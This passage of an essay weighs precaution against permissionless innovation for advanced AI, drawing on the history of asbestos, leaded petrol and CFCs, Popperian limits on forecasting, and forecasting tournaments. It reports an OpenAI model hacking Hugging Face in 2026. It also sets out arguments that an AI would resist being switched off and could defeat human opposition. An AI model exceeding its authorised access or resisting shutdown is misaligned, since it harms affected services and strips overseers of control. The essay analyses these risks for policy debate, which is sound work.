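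Trial and error also works only if each trial is small compared with society and its harm appears before everyone has copied it. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, describes a free society in which very large numbers of people make "small forays into the world". Some of them are harmed, and the others learn from it. A company that releases an AI system to the whole world on one day does not meet the first condition.

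Wildavsky did not mean his argument only for minor harms. According to a review for the Cato Institute, his book concentrates on improbable but severe accidents. But he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years before the book, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, considered a world in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. They wrote that people in such a world would need to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". Critics of rapid AI development can accept Wildavsky's argument in full and reply that advanced AI may put us in such a world.

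### Harms that people noticed late

Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) all looked safe enough to sell widely. Each was in use for decades before a ban.

| Technology | In use from | Early warning | Ban | Years from warning to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos in Britain | 1870s | 1898 | 1999 | 101 |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 1923 | 1925 | 1996 | 71 |
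| CFCs in rich countries | about 1930 | 1974 | 1996 | 22 |

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain introduced rules on dust in 1931 but did not ban the last uses of asbestos until 1999, long after doctors had linked it to cancer. The cancers can take forty years to develop, so the ban cannot help people who had already breathed the fibres. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

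Warnings about leaded petrol came almost at once. Five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the next year public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison city dwellers, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that industry had raised lead in the environment far above its natural level. The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which were then being introduced. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

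The response to CFCs was the best correction of the three, and it relied heavily on anticipation as well as resilience. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Eleven years later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The world acted quickly because scientists had forecast the problem before anyone saw it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and companies developed substitutes. The ozone layer is now recovering, though the Antarctic hole will probably take until the 2060s to close.

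Supporters of innovation can fairly say that people corrected all these mistakes, and that living standards rose throughout. Critics can reply that the corrections took up to a century, and that they worked because the harm grew slowly and left most people alive to deal with it.

Luck also played a part. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his 1995 Nobel lecture that industry could have used bromine instead of chlorine in these gases, and bromine destroys ozone far more effectively. The world might then have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it.

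### From "good so far" to "good next time"

The absence of an existential catastrophe so far limits how common such catastrophes can be. If each new technology had a chance p of causing one, the chance that n technologies in a row would cause none would be (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual statistical standard, the record rules out any p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. For each break-even probability from the opening section, the table gives the number of technologies without an existential catastrophe needed to rule out any higher p.

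| Size of the loss | Break-even p | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| L = 10 × B | about 9.1% | 32 |
| L = 1,000 × B | just under 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| L = 1,000,000 × B | about 0.0001% | about 3 million |

Whether history contains enough cases depends on what counts as a case, which is a form of the reference-class problem. Patent offices have registered millions of inventions, but most of them, such as an improved zip, could never have killed everyone. Suppose that only 24 past technologies, among them the steam engine and electricity, changed the world as much as AI might. Their clean record is consistent with any p up to about 11.7 per cent, so it would not justify permission even if L were only ten times B.

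The calculation also assumes that p is constant. If technologies become more powerful over time, most of the harmless cases come from a period when people could do less damage. The technologies most capable of killing on a vast scale, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, are recent and few. Governments also control both closely, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen under permissionless innovation.

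Much of the wider record has the same problem. The good results came from innovation and regulation together, and the record alone cannot separate their effects. For example, aircraft became very safe under strict certification, and new medicines usually have to pass trials before doctors can prescribe them.

### Nobody records a fatal innovation

The record may also understate the risk of disaster, because only survivors can keep one. If 1,000 planets each developed a technology with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, about 500 would suffer one. If only one disaster in ten left any survivors, everyone would die on about 450 of those planets, and some people would survive on about 50. Historians on the remaining 550 planets would find that only about 9 per cent of them had suffered a disaster, although the true rate was 50 per cent.

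In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people underestimate the most destructive natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, because nobody could observe a history in which one had killed everyone. They called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". If an event would certainly kill everyone, they thought, its absence from history should give us no confidence that it is rare.

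Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument leaves out some of the evidence. Survival is more likely if disasters are rare, so the fact that the planet is still inhabited is evidence of a low rate. Given survival, the observed rate of disasters does understate the true rate, but Thomas shows that with a long enough record the two effects cancel out.

Suppose a historian is choosing between two estimates of the chance that a technology causes disaster, 50 per cent and 5 per cent, and the planet has come through ten technologies without one. If survival counts as evidence, this record is about 613 times as likely under the lower estimate. If the historian takes survival for granted, the record is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower estimate.

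Thomas compares this with a study of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas argues that we should not assume humanity's position is like the first study merely because we could not have observed our own extinction.

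The reply is persuasive for asteroids, because the hazard has a long record and changes little. It gives much weaker support to the claim that new technology is safe. Thomas accepts that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe arising from social or technological change. Even if survivorship causes no bias, 24 harmless cases are a small sample.

Near misses and smaller disasters provide information that a count of catastrophes leaves out. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If there had been ten such incidents, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would have been about 10 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance each, it would have been about 65 per cent. The incidents show that the danger was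 real, but someone still has to estimate how close each one came to starting a war. The hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in July 2026 is similar evidence for AI. A government that uses such incidents to decide how cautious to be is again estimating risk.

### Apocalypses that did not arrive

Another historical argument for going ahead starts from failed predictions of catastrophe. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay, lists the ways people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation: nuclear war, toxic pollution, the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation is still here, and the essay asks why such predictions remain so popular.

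One essay finds that large numbers of people came to believe that technology would destroy civilisation only after the First World War, when they feared ever more powerful weapons. The Industrial Revolution had produced no widespread fear of this kind, and the public took little notice when some nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out. The essay concludes that a common social pattern helps these beliefs spread, whatever the merits of each one, but it grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should assess separately.

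If people predict disaster whether or not there is real danger, the popularity of a prediction is no evidence that it is true. That is a good reason to ignore how many people fear AI, or how many views a post about it gets. The estimated probability of disaster should then rest on the remaining evidence, and it need not be close to zero.

The failed predictions count heavily against anyone who was certain of disaster, but much less against someone who thought it merely possible. If each of the five earlier dangers had an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, there was still a 59 per cent chance that none of them would. Hubinger's estimate for AI is just above 10 per cent, so five failed predictions are about what someone who gave each earlier danger similar odds would expect.

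Some predictions may also have failed because people acted on them. Palladium notes that fear of another war helped create the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships. Those efforts did not prevent the Second World War, but the Montreal Protocol limited the damage to the ozone layer. The outcome is not yet known for nuclear war and global warming.

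## The Popperian argument that future knowledge cannot be forecast

Karl Popper thought he could prove that nobody can forecast the course of history, however good their record so far. This is a stronger claim than a list of failed prophecies can support, since the list shows only that people have often been wrong about technology. Popper's followers apply his argument to AI. If they are right, officials cannot estimate the probability of catastrophe, even with more evidence or better forecasters.

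### Popper's argument

Popper published the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He used "historicism" to mean the belief that social science should predict the course of history, and can do so by discovering history's laws or trends. Marxism, which taught that capitalism must give way to socialism, was a leading example. The argument has five steps.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
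2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can predict events in the way that physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has an aim that it cannot achieve.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a short essay on the preface, illustrates this with the internet. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work would already have made the discovery, making it part of the knowledge of 1957.

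Popper also had a formal proof, published in *The Open Universe* (1982). The machine learning researcher Vaden Masrani notes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* that Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing. The proof concerns a predictor, human or mechanical, that tries to predict its own future results. Suppose a machine will finish a calculation on Friday. To give the answer on Monday, it would have to finish the calculation by Monday, so it would have reached the result early instead of predicting it. A faster machine could predict the slower one's answer, but the faster machine's own results would remain unpredicted. Popper extended this argument to whole societies. A society contains all its own predictors, so it has no outside predictor that could work out what it will learn.

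### What follows from it

Popper accepted that social scientists can still predict some developments under certain conditions, as when an economist predicts that a cap on rents will cause a shortage of flats. His argument rules out predictions only to the extent that new knowledge could change the outcome.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. It imagines a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. That reason is true, but it doesn't prove that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper defines future knowledge as what we don't yet know, and logic alone can't establish how much of it there will be. The essay confidently expects a lot, because there always has been, which is a good reason but one based on experience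 rather than proof.

Popper's logic applies to the content of a discovery, but people can sometimes foresee a discovery without knowing its content. In the early twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Physicists today can expect that someone will eventually reconcile quantum mechanics with gravity, though none of them can write down the theory. Popper's logic doesn't show that nobody can judge whether a discovery is coming, roughly when, or how dangerous it might be, and those are the questions a government has to answer about AI. The argument proves that nobody can calculate p by first working out all the discoveries on which it depends, but not that p is impossible to estimate.

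### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch develops Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He distinguishes between prediction, which follows from a good explanation of how something works, and prophecy, which is a claim to know things that depend on knowledge nobody has yet created.

In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast the future of energy. This person would leave out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. A forecaster who somehow knew about nuclear power might conclude that the world would need far less fossil fuel by the middle of the century and so would not warm. That would also be wrong, because nobody in 1900 could foresee new political and moral ideas, such as those of an environmental movement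 that opposed nuclear power.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Walker asked whether people should use such figures to decide which risks to address. Deutsch answered "absolutely not", but made an exception for probabilities that come from good explanations. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but Deutsch says they cannot do so for objects from the Oort cloud, a distant region of icy bodies, or from elsewhere in the galaxy.

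With that exception, the dispute over AI is about whether anyone has a good explanation of what advanced AI would do. Deutsch thinks he has one. In *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, an interviewer questions him about his view that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that could think about anything a person can, will pose no greater risk than humans do. People who fear AI also have explanations, for example that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop humans from switching it off. By Deutsch's standard, these are rival conjectures to criticise, and calling one of them prophecy does not refute it.

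### Optimism, and precaution turned round

Chapter 9 of the book introduces the principle of optimism, which Deutsch states in *The Principle of Optimism* as "All evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only ignorance of how to do it can stand in the way. In *The Bright Side*, an extract from the chapter, he applies this to disease. A sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, so there is a cure to be found. He calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success".

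The extract also retells an old story about a prisoner who escapes execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, or the prisoner might find a trick that makes the horse seem to talk. Each way out may be unlikely, but only one has to work, and the prisoner cannot list them all because some depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

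Deutsch then uses the precautionary principle to argue for innovation. He argues that past civilisations collapsed because they were poor and knew too little, so their caution about new ideas harmed them. Pessimists believe that our civilisation is different and already knows enough that innovation endangers it more than ignorance does. Deutsch replies that we cannot be sure of this, because our knowledge may have dangerous gaps and our wealth may be too small to cope with unforeseen problems. He concludes that precaution itself would confine us to "the policy that would always have been salutary in the past", namely innovation.

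This is an effective reply to anyone who treats the status quo as safe, but it is a weaker argument for innovation. Popper's followers deny that past success makes a rule any more likely to succeed again, so they can use the word "always" against an opponent but not to support their own policy. The examples also support a narrower policy than promoting innovation in general. Deutsch told Walker that a little more knowledge of hygiene, farming and irrigation could have saved earlier civilisations. Such knowledge helps people survive particular dangers, and a government could promote its modern equivalents, such as vaccines and asteroid defences, while restricting a technology that creates a new danger.

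Deutsch offers an explanation in place of the historical record. Like Wildavsky, he holds that knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, protects people against dangers nobody predicted. He uses this idea against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing beads from an urn, where white beads are beneficial technologies and a black bead is one that destroys civilisation. Deutsch replies that each white bead drawn reduces the number of black ones.

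Suppose the first bead has a 1 per cent chance of being black. If the chance stays the same, the probability of at least one black bead in 100 draws is 63 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the draws continue. If each white bead instead makes the next draw 5 per cent less risky than the last, the probability of ever drawing a black bead is only about 18 per cent. Deutsch's correction therefore makes a large difference, but the 18 per cent is the same whether people draw quickly or slowly. Drawing faster helps only against dangers from outside the urn, such as an asteroid that might arrive while civilisation is still unprepared. The 5 per cent is also invented, and nobody could know the real figure, or whether it is positive, without knowing what future technologies will do.

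### Whether the remedy arrives in time

The principle of optimism contains a condition about time. Deutsch writes that either the laws of physics forbid eliminating an evil "in a given time with the available resources" or there is a way to do it. If the time is too short, the first alternative applies and the evil is not prevented.

People are safe from a danger if they have a working remedy before it arrives. Deutsch's principle implies that a remedy exists for any danger that physics allows people to overcome, but not that they will have it in time. Both dates depend on discoveries that nobody has made, so if Popper's argument prevents anyone from forecasting when the danger will arrive, it also prevents anyone from forecasting when the remedy will. A government that dismisses the danger as unpredictable therefore cannot count on having the remedy in time.

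Deutsch acknowledges this. He told Walker that an asteroid could come from an unexpected direction when we lacked the nuclear-powered spaceships needed to deflect it, and that he did not know what people could build in the time left. He also agreed that there is a good case that the world is doing too little to prepare for artificially caused pandemics. His answer is to create knowledge faster. This is plainly right for asteroids, because research does not make them arrive sooner. But AI research may bring forward both the danger and the defence against it, so whether faster research helps depends on which it brings forward more.

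The story of the prisoner has the same difficulty. He needs only one of many unlikely escapes to succeed, but the same reasoning applies to disasters, since only one of many unlikely ones has to happen. If the prisoner cannot list all the ways out, nobody can list all the ways a new technology might go wrong either. The prisoner also had nothing to lose by the bargain because he was going to die anyway, whereas a society that is not under sentence of death does have something to lose.

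### Masrani and Chugg against credences

Deutsch's argument inspired two critics to attack the use of credences about the distant future. In *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, Masrani (2020) criticized a working paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argued that the best actions are usually those with the best effects on the very long-run future. Ben Chugg, who works on statistics and machine learning, wrote a companion essay, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*.

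The working paper describes an imaginary donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 to give. It assumes that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people will live in the future, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of the billion, so it saves

10¹⁵ × 0.00001 × (1 / 100,000) = 100,000 lives

in expectation. The same gift to a malaria charity, at $3,500 a life, saves about three. Masrani objects that researchers measured the malaria figure, while the authors simply assumed the others. If the reduction in risk were 35,000 times smaller, the two gifts would be equally good, and no data could show which assumption is closer to the truth. Greaves and MacAskill later removed the example, and replaced the single population figure with six scenarios ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵ future lives. Masrani thought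 this repeated the mistake six times.

Masrani also argues that the expected size of the future is undefined, because there are infinitely many possible futures. In an endless row of alternating white and black balls, half seem to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones follow each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. Masrani concludes that neither the proportion of black balls nor the probability of human extinction has any meaning. In *A response to the EA forum*, he reports that most readers rejected this argument but could not agree on what was wrong with it. One answer is that a forecaster can give "extinct by 2100" and "not extinct by 2100" probabilities that add up to one without counting futures. Tomorrow could also go in infinitely many ways, and meteorologists still give a chance of rain. The objection is more serious for the size of the future than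 for the probability of extinction.

Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked why people can plan for climate change in 2100 but not for AI, when the two seemed to differ only in degree. Masrani replied that climate forecasts rely on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rely on trends, which can stop. A child who grows a foot a year for two years will not be fifty feet tall at fifty. This is a good reason not to extend a graph of computing power for decades. But physicists can forecast only how much the planet will warm if people emit a certain amount of greenhouse gas, and emissions depend on technology and politics. Popper allowed such conditional forecasts. Engineers can make them about AI too, for example about what a system will do if it has certain abilities and lacks certain safeguards, although they have no theory as well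 tested as the greenhouse effect.

In 2024 Masrani and Chugg defended their views in *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a debate with Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who has feared AI since 2007. Chugg declined to give a p(doom), saying that any number would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day. He pointed out that if one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 50, the next question is always why, and the experts then argue about incentives and arsenals. In Chugg's view, the numbers add nothing to those arguments. Masrani was willing to rate the strength of a belief on a ten-point scale, but he refused to call the rating a probability because people would then compare it with figures from real data, as Ord does when he lists AI beside volcanoes and asteroids.

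Shapira asked them whether they would stake $10 against his $1,000 on either candidate in the American presidential election, and Chugg said yes. That bet makes sense only for someone who thinks the chosen candidate has at least about a 1 per cent chance of winning. Chugg accepted that one could call this an expected value, but insisted that it was not the quantity statisticians calculate.

Shapira then cited Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, and said that events it rated at 70 per cent had happened about 68 per cent of the time. Masrani replied that this accuracy holds only over short periods, perhaps a year, and that many of the questions are easy. Shapira rightly treated this as a large concession. There is no data set of past cases from which to calculate the chance that Russia will invade Ukraine by a certain date. If people can attach useful probabilities to such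 events a year ahead, then a probability can be useful without such data.

The remaining Popperian claim is that people can forecast only so far ahead. That limit should depend on how much new knowledge appears in the meantime rather than on how many years pass. A forecast for fifty years of medieval farming might be more reliable than one for five years of AI research. Faster progress in AI therefore makes forecasts of both disaster and safety less reliable.

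### Winning without showing the moves

People who fear advanced AI argue that one can expect a much more capable system to defeat human opposition without knowing how it would do so. They compare this to playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. No opponent can predict his moves, because a player who could would be just as good, but almost anyone can predict that he will win.

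Popperians can reply that we understand chess, because its rules never change, Kasparov's record is public, and games are much alike, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligent machine compete with humanity. This is true and a good reason to be less sure about AI than about chess. But Popperians who make this reply give up the claim that logic forbids such forecasts. The result of Kasparov's game is predictable even though he creates new ideas at the board, so the quality of an AI forecast depends on how well people understand the system and the contest.

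The Popperians make forecasts of this kind themselves. Masrani calls the prediction that "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" completely nonsensical. If so, the claim that we will not have it is nonsensical too, and a policy that relies on a long wait has no better basis than one that expects AGI soon. Yet *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, lists among the points of a talk by Deutsch that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that there is no sign it is imminent. Deutsch is stricter with himself elsewhere. When Walker asked him about a passage in his book that seemed to promise an end to ageing within a few lifetimes, he said that if he had put a date on it, he had been wrong to do so.

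### Häggström and the burden of proof

Popper pointed out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström uses the word "vulgopopperian" for people who misuse this point by finding a similar asymmetry in every dispute. They put the whole burden of proof on the hypothesis they dislike and, until somebody proves it, treat the other one as true.

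Häggström had in mind two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, who dismissed worries about superintelligence at a seminar. He sets out two hypotheses. Under the first, superintelligence is too hard for humans to achieve by 2100, except by extreme luck. Under the second, it is within reach by then if technological progress continues. His colleagues treated the first like the claim that all swans are white, so that only an actual superintelligent machine could refute it. Häggström then imagines an opponent who makes the reverse case, arguing that if superintelligence is out of reach, there must be a provable obstacle, and that we should assume it is within reach until someone identifies that obstacle. Both sides mistakenly presume that one hypothesis is true until it is refuted.

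Dubhashi compared the fear of AI to the fear that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists had examined the black hole scenario and given strong arguments that its probability was small, but that nobody had done the same for AI.

One reader replied to Häggström by citing an article by Deutsch and arguing that AI methods of the time contained no mechanism from which superintelligence could develop. This is a better reply than an appeal to the burden of proof, because it criticises the content of the hypothesis. Häggström considered Deutsch's view respectable, and understood it as the claim that creativity involves something nobody yet knows how to formalise. But the reader was judging the AI of about 2017, and this kind of criticism has to be checked again as the systems change.

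Deutsch offers Popperians a more general defence. He told Walker that people should act on the explanation whose rivals have failed under criticism, rather than on what might be true, since almost anything might be. For example, a driver on a motorway could be a hologram, but that possibility is no reason to step into the road. The rule works well when only one explanation survives criticism. With AI, informed people have criticised both the case for danger and the case for safety for years, and neither side has given up. A critical rationalist therefore has no best explanation to act on and needs some other way to choose.

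### Popper's own politics

Popper's advice for acting without knowing the future was to reform piecemeal, which is different from favoring innovation. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, he argued that a reformer should change one thing at a time, compare the result with what was expected, and watch for unwanted effects. He warned against any reform so large and complex that nobody could tell which causes had produced which effects.

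Supporters of permissionless innovation can say that markets work this way, and for most products they are right. But Popper's reason for trying things out, like Wildavsky's case for trial and error, no longer applies where an error would make further correction impossible. Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* shares Popper's commitment to error correction. A Times Higher Education review quotes the book's line that "error correction is the beginning of infinity".

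Popper made a similar argument about government in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He proposed replacing the question of who should rule with the question of how to design institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. Following this advice does not require estimating how likely a bad ruler is. A safety engineer could apply it to AI by limiting what a system can do if it turns out badly, however likely that is.

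Popper's ethics also affect what should count as a benefit or a loss. In passages that Masrani quotes, Popper tells reformers to fight poverty, disease and other present evils instead of working towards an ideal society. He adds that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. Masrani uses this against longtermists, and it weakens any L made up mostly of people who might live in a million years. It also weakens B, except for benefits such as cures for diseases that people have now. Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, so most of the deaths would be of people already alive. Someone who accepted Popper's ethics could take that danger seriously without any view about the distant future.

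This does not justify every precaution. Deutsch says the policing that Bostrom discusses is a recipe for totalitarianism. A Popperian has good reason to fear it, because a world authority powerful enough to stop all dangerous research might also be able to prevent its own removal. A licensing rule for the most powerful AI systems that expires after two years unless parliament renews it would be much closer to what Popper recommended.

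## Whether estimates of catastrophe can be justified or tested

Popper's followers think nobody could ever put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a weaker claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that somebody might one day find a sound basis for such a number, but they think nobody has one now. In a new preface to the 2026 reissue, they wrote that recent estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

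Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people because of a forecast has to explain why the forecast is credible. A tipster giving odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to, because listeners can ignore the odds. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They apply this principle to limits on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Such limits would heavily burden some companies and users, who may not believe in the danger the limits are meant to prevent.

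This principle doesn't clearly favour letting companies build AI. If a government allows it, people who fear AI can't opt out of the risk, and they can reasonably reject the belief that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. That rule determines who has to make the argument, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

### Where a probability could come from

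A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, calculating from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, and even for car accidents there is more than one reasonable choice. Insurers who use different sets of drivers might get estimates that differ by 20 per cent, which is close enough for their purposes. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

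Rough estimates of the risk vary widely with the choice of reference class. A mammal species lasts about a million years on average, which implies about a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction per century. If the class is the 24 harmless transformative technologies imagined earlier, the chance that the next one causes a disaster is about 4 per cent (1/26), by Laplace's rule of adding one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. If the class is human species that shared the planet with a more capable rival, such as the Neanderthals, the estimate is far higher, because nearly all of them died out.

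Calling an estimate of catastrophe a degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference-class problem. Before assigning a credence to a one-off event, people have to decide what kind of event it is, and different descriptions can lead to different estimates. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability.

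The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, is more hopeful that unusual events can be forecast. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but forecasters could still look at past failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the problem is one of degree, but they think extinction through AI has much less precedent than anything Tetlock had in mind.

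Astronomers can estimate the risk of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact by calculating from a theory, even though no one has recorded such an impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky for long enough to ruin farming.

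The danger from large asteroids can be estimated from small ones because both obey the same physics. Attempts to make a similar estimate for AI usually assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then guess how much that is. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the machine.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would change it. AI forecasters have no equivalent baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A p(doom) of 5 per cent might therefore mean that the danger is small, or that it is large but the forecaster expects people to deal with it. Those readings have opposite implications for a government deciding whether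 to relax its safeguards.

### How many forecasts it takes to expose a bad forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that we can learn almost nothing from forecasters' records about how well they judge rare events. On their view, a good record does little to support an estimate of catastrophic risk that the forecaster can't explain.

Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent, even for an event with a true chance of one in a million. F is plainly better. Researchers compare forecasters with scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). If the one-in-a-million event doesn't happen, F's penalty is practically zero and G's is 0.0001, so both look excellent. The logarithmic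 score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, separates them only slightly better.

Call G's lowest forecast ε, which here is 0.01, and let the true probabilities be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average gap between the two forecasters' scores is then about

logarithmic score: ε² / 4 = 0.000025

Brier score: ε³ / 3 = 0.00000033

Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1. Distinguishing a gap of size d from chance then takes many more than 0.1/d² forecasts. That formula gives 160 million for the logarithmic score and 900 billion for the Brier score, which they round to a hundred million and a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

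That conclusion depends on their briefly stated assumption that F and G forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in the same way and mostly cancels out. The table shows roughly how many questions are needed for a 95 per cent chance that F scores better.

| Test | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | a hundred million | a trillion |
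| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true chances below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

A test with a thousand questions about rare events is large but feasible, especially for AI forecasters, which don't get tired. Distinguishing a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million, however, takes tens of thousands of questions. A forecaster who did well on rare earthquakes and bank failures might also be very bad at forecasting AI, so the reference-class problem applies here too. That problem is a stronger objection to p(doom) than the number of questions needed to score forecasters.

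Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to give a higher estimate.

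The last point is weaker than it looks, because reporting an average above the middle value need not exaggerate the risk. A forecaster might think the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent or 0.0001 per cent. The middle value is 0.01 per cent, but the average is about 0.34 per cent, and the scoring rule rewards reporting the average. An official also needs the average to calculate an expected loss.

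### The tournament and what happened next

The most thorough attempt to get good estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, run in 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

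For the extinction of humanity through AI by 2100, Narayanan and Kapoor report these results:

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but wrote that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Narayanan and Kapoor read the arguments and found no quantitative models behind the estimates. Participants speculated, for instance, that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might leave the Earth alone and look for resources in space.

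A follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent, much like the figures in the opening section. Over the next thousand years, though, the concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance, and the sceptics 30 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm would occur.

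Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the 172. Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

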